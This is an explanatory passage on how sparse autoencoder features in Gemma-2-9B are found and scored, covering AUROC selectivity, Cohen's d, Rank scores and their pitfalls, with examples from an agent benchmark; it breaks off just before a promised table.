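# Scoring discovered features in language models: activation, rank, steering and the overall score

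## Features, sparse autoencoders and the task of finding a feature for a concept

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Between input and prediction, the network computes long lists of numbers, and mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what those numbers represent. Much of this research studies features, which are directions in the model's internal state that ideally correspond to something a person would recognise, such as Portuguese text, cats or tax forms. Researchers have built public collections of millions of features, and people and AI agents search them for the one that best represents a given concept. Several scores exist for judging a candidate, and a feature can do well on one and badly on another, in large part because of how features are made.

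### The internal state and its neurons

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a vector (an ordered list of a few thousand numbers) for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers (42 in Google's Gemma-2-9B). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. Later layers can use the results of earlier layers only through this total. The internal state, $h$, is the value of the vector at one token and one layer.

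An obvious place to look for meaning is the neuron, a unit inside a layer that outputs a single number. Researchers can run a lot of text through the model, collect the passages where one neuron's output is high, and see what they have in common. Often they have very little in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In an image model, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Responding to several unrelated things in this way is called polysemanticity. A single concept may also be spread over many neurons, as *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) points out.

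The usual explanation is superposition. A model can use far more concepts than it has neurons, so it represents each concept with its own combination of neurons, and these combinations overlap. Two overlapping combinations interfere only when both are active at once, which is rare because most concepts are absent from most texts.

Superposition is probably not the only cause of polysemanticity. Bricken and colleagues give a small example in which a polysemantic neuron lowers the loss without superposition. The example has one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations, A, B, C and D, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits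 its probability between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron that fires on both.

Recent work has reopened the question of how hard neurons are to interpret. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a model's verbs agree with their subjects. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from recursive generalization across related patterns. If so, the passages that activate a neuron have more in common than they seem to. But even when a small set of neurons controls a behaviour, those neurons may not have simple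 descriptions, and researchers still mostly use learned dictionaries to look for single units that match single concepts.

### How a sparse autoencoder reads and writes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the internal states of a finished language model. It rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. It works in two steps:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

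$$\hat h = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{f} z_f\, d_f$$

For each feature $f$, the encoder multiplies $h$ by that feature's encoder vector (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$), adds a constant and applies the function $\sigma$, which sets most results to zero and never outputs a negative number. The result is $z_f$, the feature's activation on this token. The decoder then multiplies each feature's decoder direction $d_f$ by $z_f$ and adds up the products to get $\hat h$, an approximation of the original state.

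*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) presents a family of dictionaries in which $\sigma$ is the JumpReLU function. Each feature has its own learned threshold, and JumpReLU leaves values above it unchanged and sets values below it to zero. Training minimises the squared distance between $h$ and $\hat h$ plus a penalty for every active feature. Without the penalty, a dictionary with many more directions than $h$ has entries could rebuild $h$ in endless ways, nearly all meaningless. Training also keeps every decoder direction at length 1, so a feature with an activation of 20 contributes a vector of length 20 to the sum.

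In this toy example, the state has two numbers and there are three features. The concept names are just labels. Both bias terms are zero and every threshold is 0.5.

| Feature | Encoder vector (reads) | Decoder direction (writes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, "Portuguese" | (1, −0.75) | (1, 0) |
| 2, "Spanish" | (0, 1.25) | (0.6, 0.8) |
| 3, "recipe" | (−1, 0) | (−1, 0) |

Suppose the state is $h = (5,\ 0.2)$. The encoder computes:

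- Feature 1: 5 × 1 + 0.2 × (−0.75) = 4.85, which passes the threshold.
- Feature 2: 5 × 0 + 0.2 × 1.25 = 0.25, which is below 0.5 and becomes 0.
- Feature 3: 5 × (−1) + 0.2 × 0 = −5, which also becomes 0.

So $z = (4.85,\ 0,\ 0)$, and the decoder returns 4.85 × (1, 0) = (4.85, 0). The rebuilt state differs from the original by (0.15, 0.2), a distance of 0.25. Real autoencoders also leave this kind of error. For the state (4.8, 2.4), the activations are 3, 3 and 0, and the decoder returns 3 × (1, 0) + 3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.8, 2.4), with no error.

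The encoder and decoder vectors in the table differ so that the autoencoder can tell similar features apart. The decoder directions for "Portuguese" and "Spanish" point roughly the same way, as one might expect of similar languages. If the autoencoder also used the "Spanish" decoder direction for reading, the state (5, 0.2) would score 5 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 3.16 on it, and "Spanish" would look strongly active on a state that is almost pure "Portuguese". The encoder vector for "Spanish" avoids this by pointing further away from "Portuguese". Bricken and colleagues found the same pattern in a trained autoencoder, where three features for different kinds of base64 strings (base64 is a way of encoding data as text) had similar decoder directions but encoder vectors that were further apart.

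A feature can therefore be treated as a pair of vectors, an encoder vector that reads and a decoder vector that writes. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) analyze features as such pairs and measure how closely the two vectors align by their cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. In the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, the average cosine per layer is about 0.8, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. It is well below the Gemma values in a comparable set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. (In the toy case, features 1 and 2 both have a cosine of exactly 0.8.) Gemma Scope training starts each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector and then lets the two diverge, so the autoencoder learned the difference between them.

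People usually name a feature by collecting the texts on which it fires most strongly and summarising them. The summary describes what the encoder responds to, but it doesn't establish how the active feature affects the model's output, which depends on the decoder direction and on what later layers do with it.

### Dictionaries with millions of unnamed entries

The features in a trained autoencoder are numbered but unnamed. Lieberum and colleagues prefer to call these dictionary entries "latents" and keep "features" for the concepts that a model is supposed to use internally. Most other work calls the entry itself a "feature", and researchers then have to find out whether it matches a concept.

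Gemma Scope made such entries available in bulk. Google DeepMind trained autoencoders on every layer of two Gemma 2 models and on selected layers of a third. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders with over 30 million features in total, many of which probably overlap. For Gemma-2-9B-IT, the instruction-tuned version of the nine-billion-parameter model, the release covers the residual stream at layers 9, 20 and 31, with dictionaries of 16,384 or 131,072 features. A successor, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

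Larger dictionaries reconstruct the state more accurately, but they don't make it simpler to find a concept. A broad feature in a small dictionary often splits into several specialised features in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. A concept such as "tax filing" may then have half a dozen plausible candidates, each covering only part of it.

The public can browse these features on Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. Each feature has a page with the texts that activate it most, the output tokens it promotes and a box for testing new text. Visitors can search more than 50 million entries by the wording of their explanations or by running a text through a model to see which features activate. They can also steer a model by adding a multiple of a feature's decoder direction to the model's internal state while it writes.

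### The discovery task in SAEScientist-Bench

Finding a feature for a concept means searching a very long list and measuring how well candidates match the concept. *SAESCIENTIST-BENCH* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents, which are language models that can use tools over many steps, on this search. The agent receives a description of a concept and the name of one dictionary of 131,072 features for Gemma-2-9B-IT. It has to submit the number of the single feature that best represents the concept.

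There are 20 tasks and 17 concepts, because three of the concepts occur at both layers:

| Layer | Concepts |
|---|---|
| 9 | French, German, Latin, Portuguese, Spanish, Turkish, cat, gardening advice, job postings, earnings reports, portfolio allocation, tax filing |
| 20 | archaeological excavation, clinical symptom reports, pharmaceutical dosing, real estate listings, weather forecasts, earnings reports, portfolio allocation, tax filing |

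A feature's number identifies it only within its own dictionary. For the concept of earnings reports, for example, Tan and colleagues compare submissions with a human-chosen reference feature, which is number 131024 at layer 9 and 100747 at layer 20.

The agent has no network access, so it can't look the answer up on Neuronpedia and has to write its own probe texts. In each request, it can submit up to 64 texts and ask for either the features that respond most strongly to each text or measurements of particular features. The reply lists each feature's activation and its rank among all features in the dictionary. The agent can then revise its texts, drop candidates and repeat the process for up to an hour.

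A good probe set helps separate a concept from other things a feature might respond to. In one investigation of Portuguese, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tested a Portuguese passage about Sunday mornings and a Portuguese request for a restaurant table. A feature that responds to only one of these is probably tracking the topic. GPT-5.6 Sol also tested an English paragraph about Portuguese to separate the language from discussion of it, Spanish and Galician translations of the Sunday passage to separate it from closely related languages, and a list of Portuguese words to separate it from its vocabulary. For the concept "cat", Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 tested texts containing "copycat" and "catalytic converter" to identify features that respond to the letters c-a-t.

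Outside its own workspace, the agent has access only to the probe interface, which returns activations and ranks. It can measure how strongly a feature responds to text, but it can't add the feature to the model and observe the effect, so it has to guess how steering with the feature would change the model's output.

After the agent submits a feature, the evaluator runs it on test texts that the agent never saw. Positive texts contain the concept, hard-negative texts resemble it without being it, and neutral texts are unrelated to it. For Portuguese there are eight positive, eight hard-negative and four neutral sentences. One positive is a Portuguese sentence about a train that will reach the station in twenty minutes. The hard negatives include the same sentence in Spanish and in Italian, the English sentence "Portuguese grammar was discussed entirely in English", and another English sentence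 that lists *Lisboa*, *fado*, *obrigado* and *pastel* as items on a vocabulary sheet. One neutral sentence mentions when a warranty expires. The hard negatives are the main test of whether the feature is specific to Portuguese, since almost any feature with some connection to Portuguese will distinguish a Portuguese sentence from one about a warranty.

### Three questions about a submitted feature

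The most natural test of a submission is whether it fires only on the concept. A feature for Romance languages in general would respond to the Portuguese sentence about the train, but also to the Spanish and Italian ones. Comparing positive texts with the other two kinds would show this.

A feature can pass that test and still activate weakly compared with other features. Many features are active on any given text, and hundreds of them may respond much more strongly to a Portuguese sentence than a feature that cleanly detects Portuguese. So it is worth checking separately whether the feature is among the strongest in the dictionary when the concept is present.

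Both of these concern activations, which come from the encoder. The effect of adding the feature on the model's output depends on the decoder direction, and has to be tested while the model is writing. Tan and colleagues give Gemma ordinary instructions, such as explaining gravity to a ten-year-old, add the submitted feature's direction to the internal state, and check whether the reply is in Portuguese.

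In 2023, Bricken and colleagues asked that a feature's effects on later computation be consistent with the conditions under which it fires. Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't enforce this. The loss rewards accurate reconstruction and few active features, and doesn't depend on the text the model goes on to write.

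## Activation selectivity: telling the concept apart from similar text

Tan and colleagues use what they call the Activation score to measure how selectively a feature fires on its concept. The score depends only on which texts activate the feature more than others, not on how strongly they activate it.

### Counting pairs

The evaluator gives every test text a single activation, $s$, and pairs each positive text with each control text. The controls are the hard negatives and the neutral texts pooled together. A pair counts as 1 if the positive text has the higher activation, as ½ if the two are equal, and as 0 otherwise. The average over all pairs is the AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", a graph that nobody needs to draw in order to calculate it):

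$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Big(\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ > s_j^-] + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}[s_i^+ = s_j^-]\Big)$$

Here $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of positive and control texts. The result is the chance that a random positive text gets a higher activation than a random control text. A feature unrelated to the concept gets about 0.5, so Tan and colleagues stretch the upper half of the range to run from 0 to 100:

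$$\text{Activation} = 100 \times \max(0,\ 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1)$$

A feature that prefers the control texts gets 0, the same as one that is guessing.

With 8 positive and 12 control texts there are 96 pairs, so each misordered pair lowers the score by 200/96, or about 2.1 points, and each tie lowers it by half that. Claude Opus 4.8 submitted feature 27283 for Portuguese. Its activations range from 8.3 to 15.1 on the eight Portuguese sentences and are 6.7 or lower on eleven of the controls. The remaining control, an English sentence explaining the words *uma* and *não*, reaches 9.4 and outranks four of the Portuguese sentences, one by a margin too small to show after rounding. The feature therefore orders 92 of the 96 pairs correctly, for an AUROC of 0.958 and a score of 91.7.

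Averaged over all 20 tasks, the agents' scores range from 83.36 for GPT-5.6 Luna to 92.91 for Kimi K3, compared with 98.92 for the reference features. On test sets of this size, those averages correspond to about 8 misordered pairs per task for GPT-5.6 Luna, 3.4 for Kimi K3 and 0.5 for the reference features.

The half credit for ties matters more here than in most uses of AUROC, because a sparse feature is exactly zero on many texts. A feature that never fires scores 0.5 with the half credit and 0 without it. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) count only strict wins in their AUROC, so their values for rarely active features aren't directly comparable with the benchmark's.

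### Order without size, and Cohen's d

Any transformation that preserves the order of a feature's activations, such as dividing them all by ten or squaring them, leaves the AUROC unchanged because every comparison between two texts comes out the same. Even a high AUROC therefore gives no information about how strongly the feature activates.

A common alternative is Cohen's d, the difference between the two average activations divided by their typical spread:

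$$d = \frac{\bar s^{+} - \bar s^{-}}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_+-1)\,v_+ + (n_--1)\,v_-}{n_+ + n_- - 2}}$$

where $v_+$ and $v_-$ are the variances within the positive and control texts. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, include it among the seven metrics by which their agent ranks explanations. They use the conventional labels: above 0.2 is a small effect, above 0.5 medium and above 0.8 large.

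Tan and colleagues publish the activations of six submitted Portuguese features on all 20 test texts, so readers can calculate and compare both measures. The ten agents chose these six features between them in one of the benchmark's three runs.

| Feature | Submitted by | Mean on positives | Mean on controls | Cohen's d | AUROC | Activation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41424 (the reference feature) | Kimi K3 | 18.5 | 2.8 | 4.04 | 1.000 | 100 |
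| 49607 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.3 | 0.2 | 3.07 | 1.000 | 100 |
| 27283 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.2 | 2.1 | 2.95 | 0.958 | 91.7 |
| 68458 | Claude Sonnet 5, Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Luna | 3.9 | 1.8 | 1.01 | 0.729 | 45.8 |
| 114418 | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5, GLM-5.2 | 5.7 | 1.3 | 1.54 | 0.708 | 41.7 |
| 84579 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4.7 | 1.0 | 1.04 | about 0.70 | about 40 |

Cohen's d divides the gap between positives and controls by the spread of the activations, so it doesn't measure how strongly a feature activates. Dividing every activation by ten shrinks both equally, leaving d unchanged. The reference feature's gap is three times that of GPT-5.6 Sol's feature (15.7 against 5.1), but its d is only a third higher because its activations also vary more.

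Unlike the AUROC, d depends on the sizes of the gaps between activations, and this can lower a good feature's score. If three positive texts have activations of 4, 5 and 6 and three controls have 1, 2 and 3, the AUROC is 1 and d is 3. If the strongest positive then rises from 6 to 60, the separation is no worse and the AUROC is still 1, but d falls to 0.93 because the extreme value inflates the spread.

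The two measures can also disagree about which feature is better. Feature 114418 has a higher d than feature 68458 but a lower AUROC. Its activation is far above every control on five of the Portuguese sentences, which raises the average gap, but on the other three it is at or near zero and falls below the control in most comparisons. The wide margin on the first five doesn't raise AUROC further, because AUROC depends only on which activation is higher in each comparison.

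All six features exceed the conventional threshold for a "large" effect, including three with an AUROC of about 0.7, so that threshold is a weak test of whether a feature is specific to a concept. Ma and colleagues selected the 100 features in one Gemma 3 dictionary with the highest AUROC for separating reasoning from other text. These features had an average d of 0.83, a large effect, but an average AUROC of only 0.667, which would be 33 on the benchmark's scale. Selecting by d instead gave mostly the same features, so the choice of measure mattered little in that experiment.

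### From tokens to one number per text

Comparing texts requires combining a feature's activations on separate tokens into one number per text. Ma and colleagues take the maximum, which depends less on the length of the text than a sum would. Tan and colleagues take the mean of the three largest activations, leaving out special tokens such as the one that marks the start of a text.

For GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, the choice between the maximum and the mean of the top three activations changes which sentence scores higher. The feature fires on only one token of the English sentence about the vocabulary sheet, at 5.56. It fires on three tokens of the Portuguese sentence *Guarde uma cópia do documento em um lugar seguro* ("Keep a copy of the document in a safe place"), but never above 2.96. The English sentence therefore has the higher maximum, while the Portuguese sentence has the higher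 mean of the top three, at 2.60 compared with 5.56 / 3 = 1.85.

Over the full test set, scoring texts by their maximum activation gives this feature an AUROC of 0.969. Three pairs are misordered, all involving the vocabulary sheet, because the feature does not activate on the other eleven controls. Using the mean of the top three activations instead raises the AUROC to 1.000 and the feature's score from 93.75 points to 100. The same change raises the AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8's feature from 0.927 to 0.958, reducing the misordered pairs from seven to four.

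Tan and colleagues conclude that averaging filters out isolated spikes. This seems right for a language, since nearly every token of a Portuguese sentence is evidence that it is Portuguese, but it's less clear for a concept that a text may express in a single word. Suppose a feature fires at 30 on the word "cat" and nowhere else in a text. Its top-three mean is 10, so a control text where something else sets the feature off at 12 for three tokens in a row would rank higher. Neither rule is correct for every concept, and small differences in AUROC between studies that pool differently don't mean much.

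### How the hard negatives decide the score

While looking for a feature for "cat", Claude Opus 5 found a promising candidate, number 19127. On a sentence about a cat asleep on a windowsill, it had an activation of 32.92, the highest of any feature in the dictionary. Then came the "copycat" and "catalytic converter" texts:

| Text | Feature 19127 | Feature 62610 (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| "My cat sleeps on the windowsill" | 32.92 | 30.96 |
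| "Copycat killer" | 44.00 | 1.27 |
| "Catalytic converter" | 24.54 | 0.00 |

Feature 19127 responds to the letters c-a-t, and Opus 5 rejected it. Its AUROC would have depended on the control texts as well as on the feature. With the cat sentence as the positive text and the other two as controls, feature 19127 ranks the positive above one control and below the other, for an AUROC of 0.5 and a score of 0, while feature 62610 scores 100. With controls about warranties and orchestras, both features would probably score 100. In a full test set of 8 positive and 12 control texts, each control like "Copycat killer" that outranks all the positives puts eight pairs in the wrong order, which lowers the score by 16.7 points. One such control lowers an otherwise perfect feature's score to 83.3, and four lower it to 33.3.

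The Portuguese test set has a similar weakness. Only two of its twelve controls, the Spanish and Italian sentences, are in another Romance language. Suppose a feature responds equally to Portuguese, Spanish and Italian and to nothing else. Each positive text would activate it more strongly than ten controls and tie with the other two, so the AUROC would be 11/12 and the score 83.3. That is about GPT-5.6 Luna's average over all tasks, even though the feature doesn't distinguish Portuguese from Spanish. If all eight hard negatives were in Spanish or Italian, the same feature would score 33.3. If the controls were a random sample of web text with one Spanish or Italian text per thousand, it would score 99.9.

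Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found this problem when they systematically compared 18 evaluation metrics in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. One of their checks removes half of a concept's labels at random, which imitates a concept too narrow for the unit being explained, as when someone calls a detector of pets a detector of dogs. A usable metric should then drop. The version of AUROC that ranks inputs by activation and takes the concept as the correct label, as the benchmark does, dropped noticeably for only 53% of the units. The version with the roles swapped often fails to drop when a concept is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues attribute most such failures to concepts being rare. When few inputs contain the concept, the few wrongly labelled ones have little effect among thousands of easy comparisons. Plain correlation passed the checks for both narrow and broad concepts, as did metrics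 that count false alarms relative to correct detections, such as the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve.

The benchmark largely avoids this form of the problem, since 40% of its test texts are positive and two thirds of its controls are hard negatives. Studies that compare a concept's texts with ordinary web text don't, and experiments by Ma and colleagues suggest how much this can matter. For each dictionary, they took the 100 features that best separated reasoning traces from general web text. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activated each feature into the web text, often just three in a passage of 64. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 models and a version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, between 45% and 90% of these "reasoning features" became significantly more active. The features had separated the two collections partly by words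 such as "wait" and "let".

A language model then wrote counterexamples for 248 features that had withstood the inserted tokens: text that contains no reasoning but should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning that should not activate it. None of these features met the team's criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. The criteria are strict, because a feature that responds to both a cue word and the reasoning around it would fail them. The inserted tokens also had less effect in Gemma-2-9B, where about half of the candidates withstood them, but all 40 that the team tested with counterexamples failed. Still, these features' high selectivity against web text was poor evidence of what they detect.

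Hard negatives can also reverse a comparison between two good candidates. For real estate listings, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 rejected feature 84434 because it responded to advertisements for things other than housing in their own tests. They submitted feature 17219 instead. On the evaluator's texts, 84434 had an AUROC of 1.000, while 17219 had 0.917, with eight misordered pairs. The agents' evidence against 84434 was real, so either the evaluator's controls didn't test for that weakness, or 84434 responded to them less strongly than to actual listings, which would not lower AUROC.

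A feature can get a perfect score and still activate on the controls. The reference feature for Portuguese is active on seven of the twelve controls and reaches 13.0 on the sentence about *uma* and *não*, but its lowest activation on a Portuguese sentence is 14.4. Across all tasks, the reference features activate on 61% of the hard negatives, but in 99% of comparisons they activate more strongly on the text with the concept than on the hard negative. An AUROC of 1 means that some threshold separates these particular texts. Using the feature as a detector requires finding that threshold separately, and for the Portuguese feature it lies in the narrow range between 13.0 and 14.4. Treating any activation as a sign of Portuguese would produce many false alarms.

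### Features that stay silent on the concept

A feature can also fail by missing texts that contain the concept. The features in the lower half of the Portuguese table fail mostly in this way. Feature 84579 doesn't activate on three of the eight Portuguese sentences, which are about batteries, making coffee and why one solution works better than another. A positive text with no activation can at best tie with controls that also have none, and these three together lose 24 pairs' worth of credit, or 50 points. Feature 68458 doesn't activate on a sentence about children who went on playing in the rain, but has an activation of 4.5 on the English sentence about a warranty.

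Some of these failures were visible before submission. Claude Opus 5 tested feature 114418 on a passage about a trip to the bakery and measured activations of 3.81 in Portuguese and 4.50 in English, but submitted the feature anyway.

Weak responses are harder to spot from AUROC, because it counts a pair as correctly ordered whenever the text about the concept has the higher activation, however small the difference. The reference feature for tax filing at layer 9 has an activation of 32.83 on a text about itemized deductions but only 0.90 on one about Form 4868, which American taxpayers use to get more time to file. Its activation on a control text about local property tax is 0.00. Both tax-filing texts count equally as correctly ordered against the control, although 0.90 would be easy to mistake for noise.

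Even features that look easy to interpret often fail to activate on relevant text. People name a feature by reading passages that activate it, so they don't see the texts it misses. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) gave a language model 15 activating passages for each feature, had it write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. They tested 2,061 features from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million entries. Of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer.

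To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, human raters compared 62 of the failed imitations with the originals, without knowing which were which. They judged 79% of the imitations indistinguishable from the feature's activating passages, compared with 83% of real activating passages. The failures therefore seem to reflect gaps in the features rather than poor imitations.

One known cause is feature absorption. Training penalizes active features, so a general feature such as "math" may stay off on text that activates a more specific one such as "algebra". Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity falls as dictionaries get wider. This is a reason for caution about the benchmark's large dictionaries, though the paper measured other ones. Testing on eight positive texts can reveal a feature that misses a third of the concept, as with feature 84579, but could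 easily fail to detect one that misses a twentieth.

### Scoring a written explanation instead of a feature

Public collections of features often come with scores that look similar to selectivity but measure something different. The benchmark uses AUROC to test whether a feature's activations match a given concept, while most automated interpretability scores start from a feature and test whether a written explanation matches its activations.

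The two best-known scores of this kind are detection and fuzzing, which Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, introduced as cheap ways of checking explanations in bulk. One language model reads 40 short passages that activate a feature and writes an explanation, for example "pronouns that refer to a woman". Another language model, the scorer, sees only the explanation and some further passages:

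- For detection, the scorer judges whether each whole passage activates the feature.
- For fuzzing, each passage has certain tokens marked, and the scorer judges whether the marks are on the tokens that activate the feature.

To compare methods, Paulo and colleagues used 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages per feature, and drew the activating ones evenly from weak to strong. Explanations based only on the strongest activations tended to be specific but failed on the weaker ones, and a test on strong activations alone would have hidden this failure.

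Fuzzing and detection miss different flaws in an explanation. If an explanation names the right tokens but not the contexts in which they matter, it can do well on fuzzing and worse on detection, especially when the tokens are common. An explanation that describes only the general topic can pass detection, because the scorer doesn't have to find the active token. Human ratings of 81 explanations had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing and 0.59 with detection, so both scores are informative about quality, but neither could replace a careful reader.

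Neither score measures whether a feature suits a particular concept. "Words containing the letters c-a-t" might explain feature 19127 very well and score high on both, but the feature would still be a bad choice for cats as animals. A low score is also ambiguous, because the feature may be clean and the explanation wrong. For this reason, Tian and colleagues avoided written explanations. Some features also can't be described simply in terms of the input. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words related to reputation, but its explanation had a detection score of only 0.6, when guessing would score about 0.5.

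Both scores also have the problem of easy controls. If the non-activating passages come from random text, very few of them will contain the concept, so the scorer rarely sees a passage that fits the explanation but doesn't activate the feature. The feature's score then isn't lowered when it fails to activate on text containing the concept, which would explain how a feature can have an interpretability score above 0.9 and a sensitivity below 0.2. Paulo and colleagues themselves say that the selection of non-activating examples should be improved.

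Studies use the same names for these scores but define them differently. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando report detection as an F1 score on five activating and five non-activating examples. Their "Fuzzing F1" is the share of activating examples for which the scorer accepts one or two randomly highlighted tokens as the cause. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) calculates both scores as areas under the curve, and attributes most of the variance in automated interpretability scores to choices in the pipeline. The difference between a detection score of 0.8 in one study and 0.7 in another may therefore reflect the procedure more than the features.

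## Activation strength and rank: how prominent the feature is

A feature can have a perfect AUROC even if it barely fires, so Tan and colleagues score its prominence separately. Their Rank score compares the feature with the other features in the dictionary, using only the positive texts.

### Computing the Rank score

For each positive text, the evaluator gives every feature in the dictionary one activation (again the mean of its three highest token activations) and sorts all 131,072 of them. A feature's activation rank is its place in this list, with 1 for the strongest. Features that don't activate on the text at all get the worst possible rank, 131,072. The evaluator averages the submitted feature's ranks over the positive texts to get $r_f$, does the same for the reference feature to get $r_{\text{ref}}$, and calculates

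$$\text{Rank} = 100 \times \frac{2\,r_{\text{ref}}}{r_f + r_{\text{ref}}}$$

The score is 100 when the submitted feature and the reference have equal mean ranks. It approaches 200 when the submitted feature ranks far ahead of the reference and 0 when it ranks far behind. The score depends only on the ratio of the two mean ranks. A submitted feature scores 66.7 if its mean rank is twice the reference's, 50 if it is three times, and 20 if it is nine times. A submission with a mean rank of 6 against a reference at 2 therefore scores 50, as does a submission at 600 against a reference at 200, although only the first submission is among the most active features in the dictionary.

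The highest possible score also depends on the reference, because the best possible rank is 1. The Portuguese reference has a mean rank of 13, so a feature that ranked first on every text would score 185.7. If a reference feature always ranked first, no submission could score more than 100.

An agent that submits the reference feature scores 100, and these scores make up much of the agents' averages. Claude Opus 5 has the highest average, 75.35, and submitted the reference feature in 25 of its 60 investigations. Its other 35 submissions must therefore average about 58.

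### A clean but faint feature for Portuguese

GPT-5.6 Sol's Portuguese feature, number 49607, and the reference feature, 41424, both have an AUROC of 1.000. Their activations on the eight Portuguese test sentences are very different:

| Subject of the sentence | 49607 (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 41424 (reference) |
|---|---|---|
| A train reaching the station | 5.5 | 15.7 |
| Reviewing results before a decision | 2.6 | 25.4 |
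| A novel about a family by the sea | 4.7 | 18.1 |
| Keeping a copy of a document | 2.6 | 19.8 |
| Children playing in the rain | 10.0 | 19.4 |
| Research on batteries | 3.5 | 14.4 |
| Making coffee | 7.8 | 20.0 |
| Why one solution works better | 5.4 | 15.3 |

The strongest activation of feature 49607 is below the weakest activation of the reference. Tan and colleagues quote narrower ranges, 3.5 to 10.0 for 49607 and 14.4 to 19.4 for the reference, which fit only the train, rain and battery sentences. The mean rank is 642.625 for 49607 and 13 for the reference, so the Rank score is 100 × 26 / 655.625, or 3.97.

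The reference is about 3.5 times as active as feature 49607 on average, but its mean rank is 49 times better. Ranks exaggerate the difference because few features are very active on a text and a great many are slightly active. In Claude Opus 5's probes for cats and tax filing, which used the same dictionary, an activation of 30.96 ranked 3rd on one text, 9.12 ranked 172nd on another, 5.49 ranked 474th and 1.27 ranked 6,800th. If the benchmark applied the same kind of formula to mean activations, $100 \times 2\bar s_f/(\bar s_f + \bar s_{\text{ref}})$, feature 49607 would score 44. Claude Opus 4.8's feature would score 71, compared with its actual Rank score of 30.8.

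GPT-5.6 Sol first retrieved the 80 most active features on each of eight Portuguese passages, and feature 49607 was in none of the lists. The top feature on the first passage had an activation of 50.58. Sol then retrieved the top 500 and reported that 49607 appeared in nine of twelve Portuguese lists.

Sol also measured the reference feature and had a reason not to choose it. The reference activated at 20.96 and 26.81 on two Portuguese passages, but at 33.67 on an English paragraph about the Portuguese language. Feature 49607, which Sol chose, activated at 7.04, 6.62 and 0.00 on the same texts. Claude Opus 4.8 found the reference even more active, at 45.58, on a French passage about Brazil. The weaker feature detected Portuguese better on these probes, so I see Sol's choice more as a trade of strength for specificity than as a mistake.

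The final probe returned ranks as well as activations. A feature's rank depends heavily on how strongly other features fire. With an activation of 2.58, feature 49607 ranked 800th on a three-word sentence about the wind and 1,273rd on a list of Portuguese words. On an English sentence about Portuguese vocabulary, its activation was slightly higher, at 2.63, but it ranked 5,685th. When Sol extended a sentence of thanks, the activation rose from 5.49 to 6.05 but the rank fell from 188th to 211th, probably because a longer text gives every other feature more tokens to fire on.

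### How one silent text can decide the score

Suppose a feature ranks 5th on seven of the eight positive texts and doesn't activate on the last, which counts as rank 131,072. Its mean rank is (7 × 5 + 131,072) / 8, or about 16,388. Against a reference at 13, it scores 0.16, but it would score 144 without the last text.

This seems to have happened with Claude Opus 5's Portuguese feature, 114418, which has a Rank score of 0.08. That score implies a mean rank of about 32,500, so the eight ranks add up to about 260,000, close to twice 131,072. This suggests that the feature was inactive on two of the eight sentences. The published activations are consistent with this, since they are 0.0 on exactly two sentences, the ones about reviewing results and keeping a copy.

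Feature 114418 has a mean activation of 5.7 on the Portuguese sentences, slightly higher than the 5.3 of feature 49607, but its Rank score is about fifty times lower. Of the two remaining features from that run, 68458 does not activate on one sentence and 84579 does not activate on three, which limits their Rank scores to about 0.16 and 0.05. Seven of the ten agents therefore scored below 0.2 on Rank, with Activation scores between 40 and 46.

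A median or a geometric mean (the result of averaging the logarithms of the ranks) would treat silent texts very differently. The table takes a feature that ranks 5th wherever it fires and a reference that ranks 13th on every text:

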